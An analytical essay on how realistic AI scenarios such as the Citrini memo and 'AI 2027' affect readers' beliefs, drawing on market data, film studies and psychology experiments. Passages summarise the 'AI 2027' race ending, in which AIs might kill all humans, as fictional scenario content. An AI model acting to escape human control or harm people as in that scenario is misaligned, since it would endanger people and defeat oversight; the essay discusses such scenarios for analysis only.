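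According to the reply, a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, almost nowhere to invest profits, and unlimited growth in computing power. Like Marcus's eight conditions for *AI 2027*, these conditions are stricter than the story requires. Unemployment of 10.2% is far from near-total replacement, and the government in the memo does respond, but too late.

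In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman thought Citrini might be right about disruption but was "quite sure" it was wrong about the economy as a whole. He couldn't think of a case in which a new technology caused a crisis by wiping out industries. Video rental shops, for instance, disappeared within a few years without causing one. Higher productivity lowers prices, so people whose jobs are safe can buy more. The one exception he allowed was that if the losers were deep in debt, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he saw no evidence of this.

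The last two steps of the memo are about debt, so this is probably the main crux. Citrini cites one real loan to a software company and some figures on how much private lenders have at stake in software, and gives a plausible account of how losses could reach insurers. This makes the exception easier to picture, but it doesn't establish that the debts are large enough.

Other replies were about speed. Axios questioned whether companies could cut jobs so fast and whether Washington would fail to act. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a partial defence from the investor Paul Kedrosky, who pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. It shows that workers can miss out on growth for decades, although Britain's economy didn't collapse.

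The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes a poll of finance specialists on whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce share values at companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 10% agreed, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain. One of the economists, Anil Kashyap, thought large organisations reacted far faster in the memo than is plausible. The question assumed the boom would happen and covered only certain companies, so the answers don't give a probability for the memo's scenario.

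Another reply, Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (2026), copies the memo's form, including its title line and crossed-out date, but puts unemployment in June 2028 at 3.1%. Bloch calls the original internally consistent but thinks its assumptions have failed every test for two centuries. Coherence is weak evidence for either scenario if coherent stories can end at both 10.2% and 3.1% unemployment.

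### How much belief does a 1% fall represent?

Share prices offer something that most experiments on AI stories lack, a measure of belief with money behind it. Suppose the price of the S&P 500 is an average of its value with the crisis and without it, weighted by investors' credence in the crisis. Then:

fall in price = rise in credence × loss if the crisis happens

If the crisis means a 38% loss, a 1% fall in price corresponds to a rise in credence of 1/38, or about 2.6 percentage points. But Citrini measures the 38% from an imagined peak of about 8,000 in October 2026. The index closed at about 6,910 on the Friday before the memo came out. A 38% fall from 8,000 would take the index to 4,960, only 28% below that Friday's close.

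| What the crisis means | Loss | Rise in credence for a 1% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The memo's headline figure, applied to February's prices | 38% | 2.6 points |
| The index at 4,960 instead of 6,910 | 28% | 3.5 points |
| The index at 3,500, after a mortgage crisis as well | 49% | 2.0 points |

Which of the first two rows applies depends on what investors expected without a crisis. If they expected shares to rise 7% a year, the index would be at about 8,100 by June 2028. The crisis would leave it 39% below that, and the answer would again be 2.6 points.

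All these figures assume that the memo caused the whole fall. If it caused a quarter of the fall, they shrink to between 0.5 and 0.9 points. Risk aversion also shrinks them, because investors care more about losing money in a slump, when they need it most. If a dollar lost in the crisis counts as 1.5 ordinary dollars, a rise of 3.5 points becomes about 2.4.

Traders may also sell without believing the memo, because someone who expects others to panic can make money by selling first. Prices then fall even though nobody thinks the crisis is any more likely than before. Heath Terry of Citi told Bloomberg that in such a nervous market a doomsday scenario was "enough to shake some people out of their positions". An investor who believed every detail of the memo had a good reason not to sell that Monday, since in the memo the index rises another 16% before it crashes.

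If the memo did raise investors' credence by 3.5 points, whether that would be overshoot depends on where they started. Going from 5% to 8.5% multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so the increase would be justified only if the memo were 1.8 times as likely to exist in a world heading for the crisis as in one that wasn't. Going from 1% to 4.5% would require a factor of nearly five. That seems high for an essay that, as Krugman says, contained no new facts, and whose readers already knew about AI layoffs and private credit. A few may have learned something from the link between software loans and life insurers, but probably not that much.

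Investors almost certainly overreacted if the memo caused the whole fall and did so by changing what they expected to happen, but neither assumption looks safe. Anthropic's announcements were evidence of what AI could do to software companies, and some of Monday's selling may have been a reasonable response to them.

### The Martian broadcast

Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news reports. He thought both had reached a nervous audience, and he repeated the traditional account that thousands of Americans fled their homes and packed the churches.

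Historians dispute how much panic Orson Welles's 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* caused. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated in 1940 that about six million people had heard it and that at least a million were frightened. But the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, writing in *Slate* in 2013, pointed to a telephone survey from that night in which only about 2% of households were listening to Welles. They argued that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio was taking their advertising. Some listeners were certainly frightened, but probably far fewer than is commonly believed.

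Even the traditional story of the 1938 broadcast would be a poor guide to realistic AI fiction. Frightened listeners had mistaken a play for the news, whereas investors knew that June 2028 hadn't happened yet. The news coverage is more comparable. In both cases, journalists exaggerated the fiction's influence because it made a good story, and they gave the 2028 scenario too much credit for the falls in CrowdStrike and Datadog shares.

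### Two films from 1983

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the survivors in nearby Lawrence. Its makers tried hard to get the effects of the bombs right, and both supporters and opponents of nuclear disarmament expected it to change public opinion. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their views on nuclear policy.

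This fits the experiments in which stories about AI and climate change worried people without changing the policies they supported. The film is also mainly about what a nuclear war would be like, and most people already knew that it would be terrible. It spends little time on how likely a war was. Background news reports follow a crisis over West Berlin that turns into fighting in Germany, but the film doesn't make clear which side launched its nuclear missiles first.

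President Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to maintain a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, whereas many campaigners hoped the film would turn viewers against that deterrent. People who see a disaster depicted vividly can want to prevent it and still disagree about how.

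The other film, *WarGames*, is about a teenager who dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes its effect on Reagan in *Dark Territory* (2016). Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983, and a few days later he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

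The film's writers had put much the same question to Willis Ware, a computer security expert at the RAND Corporation, who told them that an outsider might well get in. Reagan couldn't tell from the film that they had consulted Ware, but he didn't need to decide how far to trust it, because he asked someone who could check the step that worried him. Vessey's findings were good evidence about military computers, and would have been just as good if the film had been nonsense.

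## Does realism disarm the reply "that's just science fiction"?

Reagan asked whether the break-in in *WarGames* could really happen, rather than dismissing it as only a film. Many people have dismissed warnings about AI that way. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who in 2023 divided the AI safety community into people worried about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times".

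In February 2026 Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave a similar reply to the Citrini memo, calling it "an interesting piece of science fiction — and I like science fiction" (Claims Journal, 2026). But he also rejected it because he said it broke some of the basic accounting rules of economics. PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* reports his explanation that AI can either raise production, income and spending, or fail to deliver on its promise. That leaves out the memo's scenario, in which AI works and the people it replaces stop spending. Still, Yared gave an argument that others can answer, so he wasn't rejecting the memo without examining it. Readers of ThinkAdvisor could easily have thought he was, because its article quoted only the words "science fiction".

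### Two arguments in the same words

People who call a claim science fiction may mean that it sounds like a film and is therefore false. Or they may mean that writers choose events for drama, so a belief that came from stories deserves suspicion.

The resemblance argument is unreliable because things in films sometimes happen. In March 1983, the day after Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, Senator Edward Kennedy mocked the idea as a "Star Wars" scheme. The United States never built the shield. A few months after Kennedy's remark, General Vessey reported that the danger in *WarGames* was real. Both ideas sounded like films, so the resemblance couldn't help anyone tell which one to take seriously.

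Someone who rejects a claim because it appears in *The Terminator* lets a screenwriter's choice lower their estimate of how likely the claim is, which is the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky complained about.

The selection argument is better. Studios would have made films about killer robots whether or not such robots were ever likely to exist, so a fear that came only from those films has no support. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, wrote a book on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. In a passage quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), he wonders whether people would fear these weapons if science fiction hadn't primed them to.

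But the selection argument doesn't justify dismissing the risk of an AI takeover, though people often want it to. Suppose films have raised someone's estimate of the chance of a takeover from 2% to 10%. Once they realise this, they should go back to 2%. They have no reason to go to zero, because the films weren't evidence against a takeover either.

The argument also doesn't work against people whose beliefs came from something other than fiction. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Even a researcher who took up the subject because of *The Terminator* may have found good arguments since, and a critic can judge those arguments directly.

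Mentioning a film also doesn't show that a belief came from one. Drezner points out that people discussing how a new technology might end the world have very few real cases to draw on. His example is Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on AI, who referred to *Jurassic Park* in a warning about the technology but also compared it with risky research on viruses.

### Do fears of AI come from films?

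Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in 2018 with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and described the results on the politics site Good Authority. They tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons. They also asked people which science-fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about weapons and half after. Neither the phrase nor the reminder of films had a significant effect overall.

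People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. The question-order effect is better evidence that science fiction affects people's views, since keen viewers may differ from other people in many ways. However, it appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find an effect in one by chance.

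When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They mostly gave moral and tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the "killer robots" label didn't change support for a ban either, and concluded that campaigners were passing on a worry people already had.

This partly answers Scharre's question, but the experiment tested only the effect of reminding people of films that almost everyone in the sample had grown up with. If decades of those films had already made the whole country more fearful, a phrase in a questionnaire might not increase that fear further. Researchers can't test this directly because they can't recruit a comparison group of Americans who have never heard of the Terminator.

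Science fiction can also be associated with enthusiasm for technology. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing technology to upload human minds to computers and to make other planets habitable (terraforming). They also thought terraforming was more likely to happen. People who felt more immersed in science fiction thought both technologies were more likely.

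People who followed science and technology news were more likely to support both technologies and to believe in them, and these links were all stronger than the ones for watching science fiction. The survey can't show what caused what, since people who already like the idea of living on Mars may seek out films and articles about it. But its results give at least as much reason to suspect beliefs that come from the news as beliefs that come from films.

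### What viewers take from a film

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked more directly what people do with a film's plot. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They held half the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. Each student described the best and worst AI futures they could imagine, then said separately what they expected to happen.

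Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, most often when describing a terrible future. One student answered the question about a negative future with just "Like the Matrix!" But only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and expected milder versions of them. One said that such films "all have a little bit of truth in them" but amplify it terribly.

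Some of them made the selection argument themselves. A student said that books and films need a conflict to attract an audience, "so, they're not painting the future". A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so negative.

Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots, but they didn't measure how often this happens. They did see students place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, which let the students accept that a danger was possible without treating it as urgent.

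People can reject a story's plot and still be influenced by it. Of eight students who said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, seven referred to it anyway. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action, though presumably nobody mistook the stories for forecasts. Green and Brock also found that labelling a story as fiction didn't make it less persuasive to their readers.

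So the students' habit of discounting films may mainly affect what they say they expect. To the extent that it works, the habit is a reasonable defence against stories chosen for drama. Readers might not apply it to a realistic story, because it doesn't look like the kind they have learned to discount. That helps them only if the story deserves more credit than a film, which they can't judge from how realistic it looks.

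### A robot behind the bar

Science-fiction settings can also affect how carefully people read. *The genre effect* (Gavaler and Johnson, 2017) compared contemporary and science-fiction versions of a story. According to Comic Sands, about 150 people read roughly 1,000 words about a character who enters a public eating place after the people there have learned that he criticized them. The place is a diner in one version and a space station galley full of aliens and androids in the other.

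Readers of the space-station version understood the story less well and thought it had less literary merit. They put less effort into working out what the characters were thinking and more into understanding the characters' world. If people read warnings about AI in the same way, a setting full of robots could lose their attention before they consider the argument.

The effect disappeared in *The literary genre effect* (Gavaler and Johnson, 2020), which used a different story and changed only one word between versions. The story begins with the narrator's daughter polishing a wine glass behind a bar, and the science-fiction version replaces "daughter" with "robot". The 204 readers understood both versions equally well and rated their literary merit about the same, whether or not they had been told beforehand that the story was of low quality. Readers of the robot version still worked harder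 at understanding its world, and those who worked hardest were the most engaged.

In The Independent's *Scientists behind ‘sci-fi makes you stupid’ study refute original research*, Gavaler explains that the first text turned out to represent only "non-literary sci-fi". The two experiments used different stories, so their results could differ because of the quality of the writing or how much of the world had changed.

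Realistic AI fiction takes place among companies, committees and budgets, so its setting is closer to the bar than to the space station. If the second result carries over, such a setting shouldn't make people read worse. But Gavaler and Johnson measured comprehension and literary merit, and a reader can understand a story and still dismiss it as science fiction.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

The 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow* is a useful test because it combines a real scientific idea with an impossible plot. In the film, fresh water pours into the North Atlantic and shuts down the current that warms Europe, a possibility scientists were seriously discussing at the time. A new ice age then arrives within days.

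Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Only 5% had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films. Most viewers took in the film's explanation of its disaster, since 83% named the fresh water as a cause afterwards.

| Question | Before | After | Change in SD |
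|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about climate change (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.39 | +0.21 |
| Likelihood of experiencing climate change in their own lifetime (1–8) | 5.55 | 5.32 | −0.13 |

Viewers became more worried about climate change but thought they were less likely to experience it. Lowe and colleagues describe the drop in perceived likelihood as weaker belief in extreme events, and suggest that viewers had classed the film's disasters as science fiction. Both changes are small, and because the study had no comparison group, they may be partly due to viewers answering the same questions twice.

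If the film did cause the fall, viewers made a mistake, because a silly film is no more evidence against ordinary climate change than it is for an ice age. They may have judged the whole category by a strange example, as people did with unusual causes of death.

A month later, 11 of the viewers discussed the film in small groups. For some, convincing special effects didn't make up for an untrustworthy source. One didn't believe any of the film's timescales and asked, "how can you freeze the world in a day?" Another complained of not knowing "exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if it had made this clear. A third said that the same film from the BBC would have made people wonder how serious the danger was.

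An American survey that year had a different result. Anthony Leiserowitz found that people who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, and thought several effects of warming on the United States were more likely. He compared people who had chosen to see the film with people who hadn't, whereas Lowe and colleagues questioned the same people twice, though only at one cinema in one city. Both studies found more concern, but together they don't settle whether the film raised or lowered belief.

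Scientists and campaigners still used the film to get attention for global warming. *Cinematic Arguments* (2006) calls this paradoxical because they were promoting a scientific argument with an obviously fictional story. The film gave them a large audience, but it also made their argument easier for sceptics to attack, since anyone could point out that the world doesn't freeze in a day.

### What realism can answer

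Realism removes much of the basis for the resemblance argument, because a story without evil robots is harder to compare with *The Terminator*. A story about familiar institutions also gives specialists something to respond to. Critics from banks, fund managers and the White House answered Citrini's memo within days of its publication, and Claims Journal collected several of their replies.

| Critic | Objection | What would help to settle it |
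|---|---|---|
| Pierre Yared, White House | The memo breaks basic accounting | Working through who earns and spends what |
| Salman Ahmed, Fidelity International | Politicians would protect workers, and AI's need for energy would slow adoption | How governments respond to early layoffs, and how fast power supply grows |
| Krishna Guha, Evercore | The economic collapse needs extreme and improbable conditions | Listing the conditions and estimating each one |
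| Ed Yardeni, Yardeni Research | Language models don't know what words mean | Whether the models can do the work, whatever they understand |
| Jim Reid, Deutsche Bank | The memo relies on narrative and emotion more than hard evidence | Evidence from outside the memo |

These replies are more useful than a remark about seeing *Terminator* too many times, because most of them name a step that might fail. They are the best evidence that realism can turn a dismissal into a discussion, but that evidence isn't very strong. Economists criticise forecasts as part of their job, and the memo had just become famous for the fall in share prices, so a memo with no invented headlines might have drawn the same replies.

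A near date should also make it harder to think of a danger as a century or two away, as the Budapest students did. But sceptics can reject the date itself, and some of the Norwich viewers found the timescales least believable.

The selection argument is much harder to answer with realism, because writers of realistic stories also choose events for drama, and readers then choose among the stories. Suppose 200 analysts each write a careful scenario for 2028, and people share only the most alarming one. A reader who sees it learns what the most alarming of 200 scenarios looks like, even if all 200 include accurate loan figures.

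Authors can answer the selection argument with evidence that supports the step in doubt and doesn't depend on the plot. Yudkowsky and Soares attempt this with the arguments in Part I of their book. Citrini's memo includes a real Zendesk loan, but the loan doesn't support the step in doubt.

So realism works best against the resemblance argument, the weak claim that a scenario is unlikely because it looks like science fiction. Citrini's invented Bloomberg headlines make the memo look less like a film, but they don't make its events any more likely. Readers who stop objecting because of the headlines are right to drop that argument, but the headlines are still a bad reason to believe the memo.

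### From "science fiction" to "speculation"

Critics who can't dismiss a story by comparing it with a film may instead call it speculation presented as analysis. Lichtenberg introduced the Citrini memo as "a highly speculative piece of financial fiction". Reid was more careful, saying that the lack of hard evidence didn't mean the memo would turn out to be wrong, and joking that people might accuse his own research of the same thing.

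Reid's version improves on "science fiction" because it's about how well the memo supports its claims. This criticism is fair when a story's charts, footnotes or memo format suggest support that isn't there, which was titotal's complaint about *AI 2027*. Realistic stories are more likely to draw this complaint than a film about robots, which isn't presented as analysis.

But people can use "speculative" as lazily as "science fiction". Every claim about 2028 was speculative in February 2026, including Ahmed's claim that politicians would step in. A critic who calls only the alarming forecast speculative treats the reassuring one as the default without giving a reason. Calling a forecast speculative is a useful criticism only if the critic also says which step lacks support.

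Critics can also attack the people making a claim instead of the claim itself, as Green did with his remark about *Terminator*. Technical detail in a story can't answer an objection to its author or to the people its author associates with. In September 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI.

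### Why the reply lost ground

By late 2026 there were signs that fewer people in power regarded advanced AI as science fiction. In October, eight months after Yared's remark, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). It's hard to set up such a force while dismissing superintelligence as science fiction. But a government can take superintelligence seriously without sharing Citrini's fears about it, and the same administration was attacking people who warned about AI.

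Realistic fiction may have contributed. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. But AI improved a great deal in the almost year and a half between that interview and the announcement, so the systems themselves could have changed people's minds.

Jason Furman chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he wrote that if he were running the council now and had to choose between 20 staff with current or future doctorates and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. The same council's acting chair had called the Citrini memo science fiction. Furman's choice doesn't show that the memo's economics were right, but he based it on what AI could already do.

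The Budapest interviews show a similar change among people with no special knowledge. In 2021–22, students often assumed that AI wouldn't produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. By 2024–25 this assumption had largely disappeared, and many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator. The later students relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind, but experience with real systems is the obvious explanation for the difference.

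Some students thought that if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently, the films might have had a point. Others thought that using ChatGPT had shown how much the films exaggerated.

Progress in AI also changes what counts as realistic. AI that speeds up AI research was central to the story in *AI 2027*, and METR has since estimated the size of that speedup at a real company. A reader who now finds the story less like science fiction may be responding to this progress, in which case a badly written version would also seem more believable than before.

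To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare people who had read realistic AI fiction with people who hadn't. In an invented example, 60% of both groups gave the science-fiction reply in 2024, but only 30% of readers and 40% of non-readers did in 2026. The 20-point fall among non-readers would have to come mostly from something else, such as better AI, news coverage or warnings from experts. Fiction could account for the other ten points of the fall among readers, but its effect is probably smaller, because people who choose to read about AI also tend to use it and follow the news.

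Nobody seems to have collected such figures, or even counted how often people give the science-fiction reply each year. Furman's experience suggests that realism has a limited effect on the impulse behind that reply. His remark had no plot, invented company or future date, yet he says the reaction was generally negative, including from many friends and former colleagues.

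## Can disclaimers, alternative endings and stated probabilities keep belief in proportion?

Writers of realistic AI fiction know that some readers will take a story for a forecast, so most of them put a notice at the top, write another ending, state the odds or add notes. Readers can take precautions of their own. Psychologists have tested versions of most of these remedies, though rarely on stories about AI.

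### Notices

The preface to Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and expresses the hope that it will prepare readers for "left tail risks", an investor's term for unlikely events with very bad results. *AI 2027* has notices at the top, at the point where the story splits, and near the end of the hopeful branch. But most of them state that the authors don't recommend what the characters do. They don't qualify the forecast, and one near the end repeats that the scenario is a forecast.

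A general warning seems to have little effect. In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students stories that contained false facts, then tested their general knowledge. Students who were warned that the stories might contain errors relied on the stories just as much. They picked up fewer false facts when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, but they still picked up some. The study tested belief in false facts, not estimates of probability, but Green and Brock's fiction labels had just as little effect on beliefs about crime.

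More specific warnings help somewhat. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010) studied people's tendency to keep relying on a piece of news after it has been corrected. Warning people about this tendency in detail reduced it more than a general reminder that the media don't always check facts. Adding a plausible alternative explanation of the event reduced it further but didn't eliminate it. "Not a prediction" is a general warning, whereas a specific one might say, "This story will probably make you think a crash is likelier than we do."

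Disclaimers and labels also get lost when other people retell a story. AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that several newspapers had implied the team was confident about 2027, although it had stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that journalists attributed his forecast to Kokotajlo even though the label beside the graphs gave Lifland's name. Krugman mentions that Welles's Martian broadcast included occasional reminders that it was a play, but these can't have helped anyone who heard about the invasion from a neighbour.

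A disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, which makes it easy to abuse. A writer can benefit from the story's influence and then point to the disclaimer when a critic objects. Readers also can't tell from "not a prediction" whether the writer thinks the story has a 40% or a 0.4% chance of coming true.

### A second ending

The *AI 2027* team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. Then they went back to October 2027 in the story and looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from there. In that version, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down. Lifland told AXRP they added the second ending for several reasons, including a worry that a single ending would make the team look more confident than they were.

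The second ending can correct a reader's beliefs only about what happens after the vote. Both branches reach superintelligence by April 2028, so readers can't learn whether progress might stall in 2026 by comparing them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of events reaching that vote roughly as described, and an even chance of each result. Each ending then has a 10% chance, which leaves an 80% chance of a future that neither ending shows. But side by side, the two endings look like the only possible outcomes, each equally likely.

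Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested something close to alternative endings in *Multiple Explanation* (1995). They asked people to explain why an event might turn out a certain way, then to judge how likely various results were. Explaining one result tends to make it seem more likely. People who explained two results showed less of this bias, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first, but only if they found the alternative plausible.

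Max Harms, reviewing *AI 2027* for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), called the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and thought the other ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles". For readers who agree, the hopeful ending may even make the grim one more convincing, by suggesting that nobody could think of a better way out. Sergey, in *LessDoom*, broadly accepts the timelines but singles out the two endings for criticism despite the disclaimers.

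Branching earlier would help more. The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds up or plateaus and whether one developer dominates or several compete, and each has a section on its assumptions. Together they cover far more possible futures than *AI 2027* does, but few people will read ten endings with the attention they give to one good story.

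More scenarios can also make judgment worse. The probabilities that Tetlock's experts gave for Canada's possible futures rose to a total of 158%. In a 2019 experiment, Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal gave both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to people forecasting demand for a product. They found that this could harm the forecasts and the production decisions that followed.

The *AI 2027* team also promised thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that some arrived but were less exciting than he had hoped. He and his colleagues had worked on theirs for over a year, and had a gifted writer to finish it. A rival scenario written in a few weekends is unlikely to be as vivid, however good its forecast is.

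A summary can leave out a story's hopeful ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes *AI 2027* as a report "predicting dire outcomes" and doesn't mention that one of its endings has cures for diseases and a settled solar system.

### Putting a number on the plot

Citrini's founder gave the memo's scenario a probability of 10–15% in *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast released six days after the memo. That estimate is much more informative than "not a prediction", and it would have been more useful in the preface.

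It's still unclear what the number applies to. If it means the memo's whole six-step sequence, each step needs a probability of about 70% given the earlier ones, which is generous for a chain that ends in mortgage defaults. If it means any financial crisis that starts with AI layoffs, it is easier to defend. A writer could remove the doubt by giving separate figures, such as 1% for this sequence, 5% for any crisis caused by AI layoffs, and 10% for unemployment that high from any cause. (These are invented.)

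Numbers are better than words for telling readers how likely a story is. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They had all agreed to the phrase, but their odds ranged from about 20% to 80%. A disclaimer that calls a story "one of many possible futures" is at least as vague.

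But a stated probability can raise readers' estimates as well as lower them. The 5% estimate in the AI Impacts polls may have lowered answers. An investor might instead have given Citrini's crisis a 3% chance, then adopted van Geelen's 12.5%. If the crisis meant a 28% loss, that increase would justify a fall in share prices of about 2.7%, well over twice the fall on the Monday after the memo.

A plot also has to turn probabilities into events. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks AIs like those in the race ending would be less than 50% likely to kill all humans, and that many of the authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote it. A short note beside the scene could explain that its authors considered the story's bleakest event roughly as likely as not, even after everything else had gone wrong.

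Readers tend to remember whichever number is most prominent. Lifland thinks the title contributed to people focusing on 2027 more than the team had anticipated, although he also thinks many moved in the right direction by taking short timelines seriously. Scott Alexander's suggestion to treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario was better guidance, but it was less prominent than the year in the title because he made it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

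### Marking what is invented

Because Citrini's narrator looks back from 2028, real statistics and invented ones appear in the same past tense.

| Statement in the memo | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Bank teller jobs grew for 20 years after cash machines arrived | History, which a reader can check |
| White-collar workers hold half of US jobs and drive about 75% of discretionary spending | A claim about the present economy, which a reader can check |
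| A friend loses a $180,000 job at Salesforce and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000 | Presumably invented |
| Growth in Mastercard purchases slows to 3.4%, credited to Bloomberg, 29 April 2027 | Invented |

A coloured margin or a small symbol would be enough to separate these. Marsh and Fazio's experiment suggests such marks should work better than a notice at the top, because they prompt readers at the moment they need to be careful. Nobody seems to have tested the marks on a scenario.

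*AI 2027* similarly uses boxes to state its uncertainty. In one at the end of 2026, it explains that the forecast so far relied on extending trends, and that progress from an AI research engineer to an AI better than all humans could be up to about five times faster or slower. In another, at October 2027, it compares predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

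Interrupting a story with disclaimers, alternative endings or probabilities makes it less absorbing, and some writers won't accept that. Notes can also make a story look better supported than it is. Branwen's hidden links separate published research from invention fairly well, but some readers were mainly impressed by the number of links.

### Is it fair to persuade people with a story?

Suppose a writer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, for good reasons that don't appear in the story. A reader starts at 1%. The information in the story justifies raising that to 2%, but the reader finds the story so gripping that they end up at 10%. Has the writer done anything wrong?

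A defender would say that the reader now has a more accurate belief and will make better decisions. The original 1% probably didn't come from careful thought either. The reader may simply have been unable to picture the danger, and a dry report wouldn't have changed that. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people find it easier to read to the end. If most people will never finish the argument, a writer who refuses to tell a story is choosing to leave them with the less accurate belief. These readers also aren't being tricked, since they know they are reading a story.

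The case against persuading readers with a story is that the story would have worked just as well if the writer had been wrong. Scott Alexander argued this in *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017), eight years before *AI 2027*, which he rewrote, came out. He grouped narrative with rhetoric and violence as weapons that serve people whether they are right or wrong, whereas logical debate favours whoever is right. A reader who reached an estimate of 10% because of a gripping story has no reason to keep it after hearing a cheerful one. The writer may also be mistaken about the 10%, and thousands of readers who were persuaded without seeing the reasons can't point out the mistake.

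Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to its authors' "millenarian thought". Readers who know it is both can at least ask whether the forecast or the fiction is persuading them.

The critics seem right that a story alone shouldn't change a reader's probability estimate. If there are good reasons to put a risk at 10%, the writer can state them, and a reader who skips them shouldn't end up at 10%. But the defenders seem right that a story can draw attention and concern without misleading anyone, as when it gets someone to read the argument or to care about a risk they already put at 5%. One test is whether the writer would be willing to tell readers how the story is likely to affect them and where to find the actual reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares come fairly close to meeting this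 test by putting their story in the middle of a book of arguments and disclaiming its details.

In July 2026, the *AI 2027* team tried to persuade readers more openly with Plan A, which recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says it "isn't another prediction" and calls it a wish list, and Axios reported it as a "prescription". Readers of a wish list can ask whether they want that future without first deciding whether it will happen.

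### Write it down, then count

Readers who want to know how much a story has changed their beliefs need a record of what they believed beforehand, because memory is a poor substitute. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to things they believed had happened. Writing down a probability before reading takes a minute, though it may make a stubborn reader cling to that number.

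After reading, it helps to judge the outcome and the scenario side by side, as counts. Tversky and Kahneman tried four versions of their question about heart attacks. Some people first estimated how many of the men were over 55, then how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack.

| What people estimated | Number of people | Broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
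| Percentages, including the share over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

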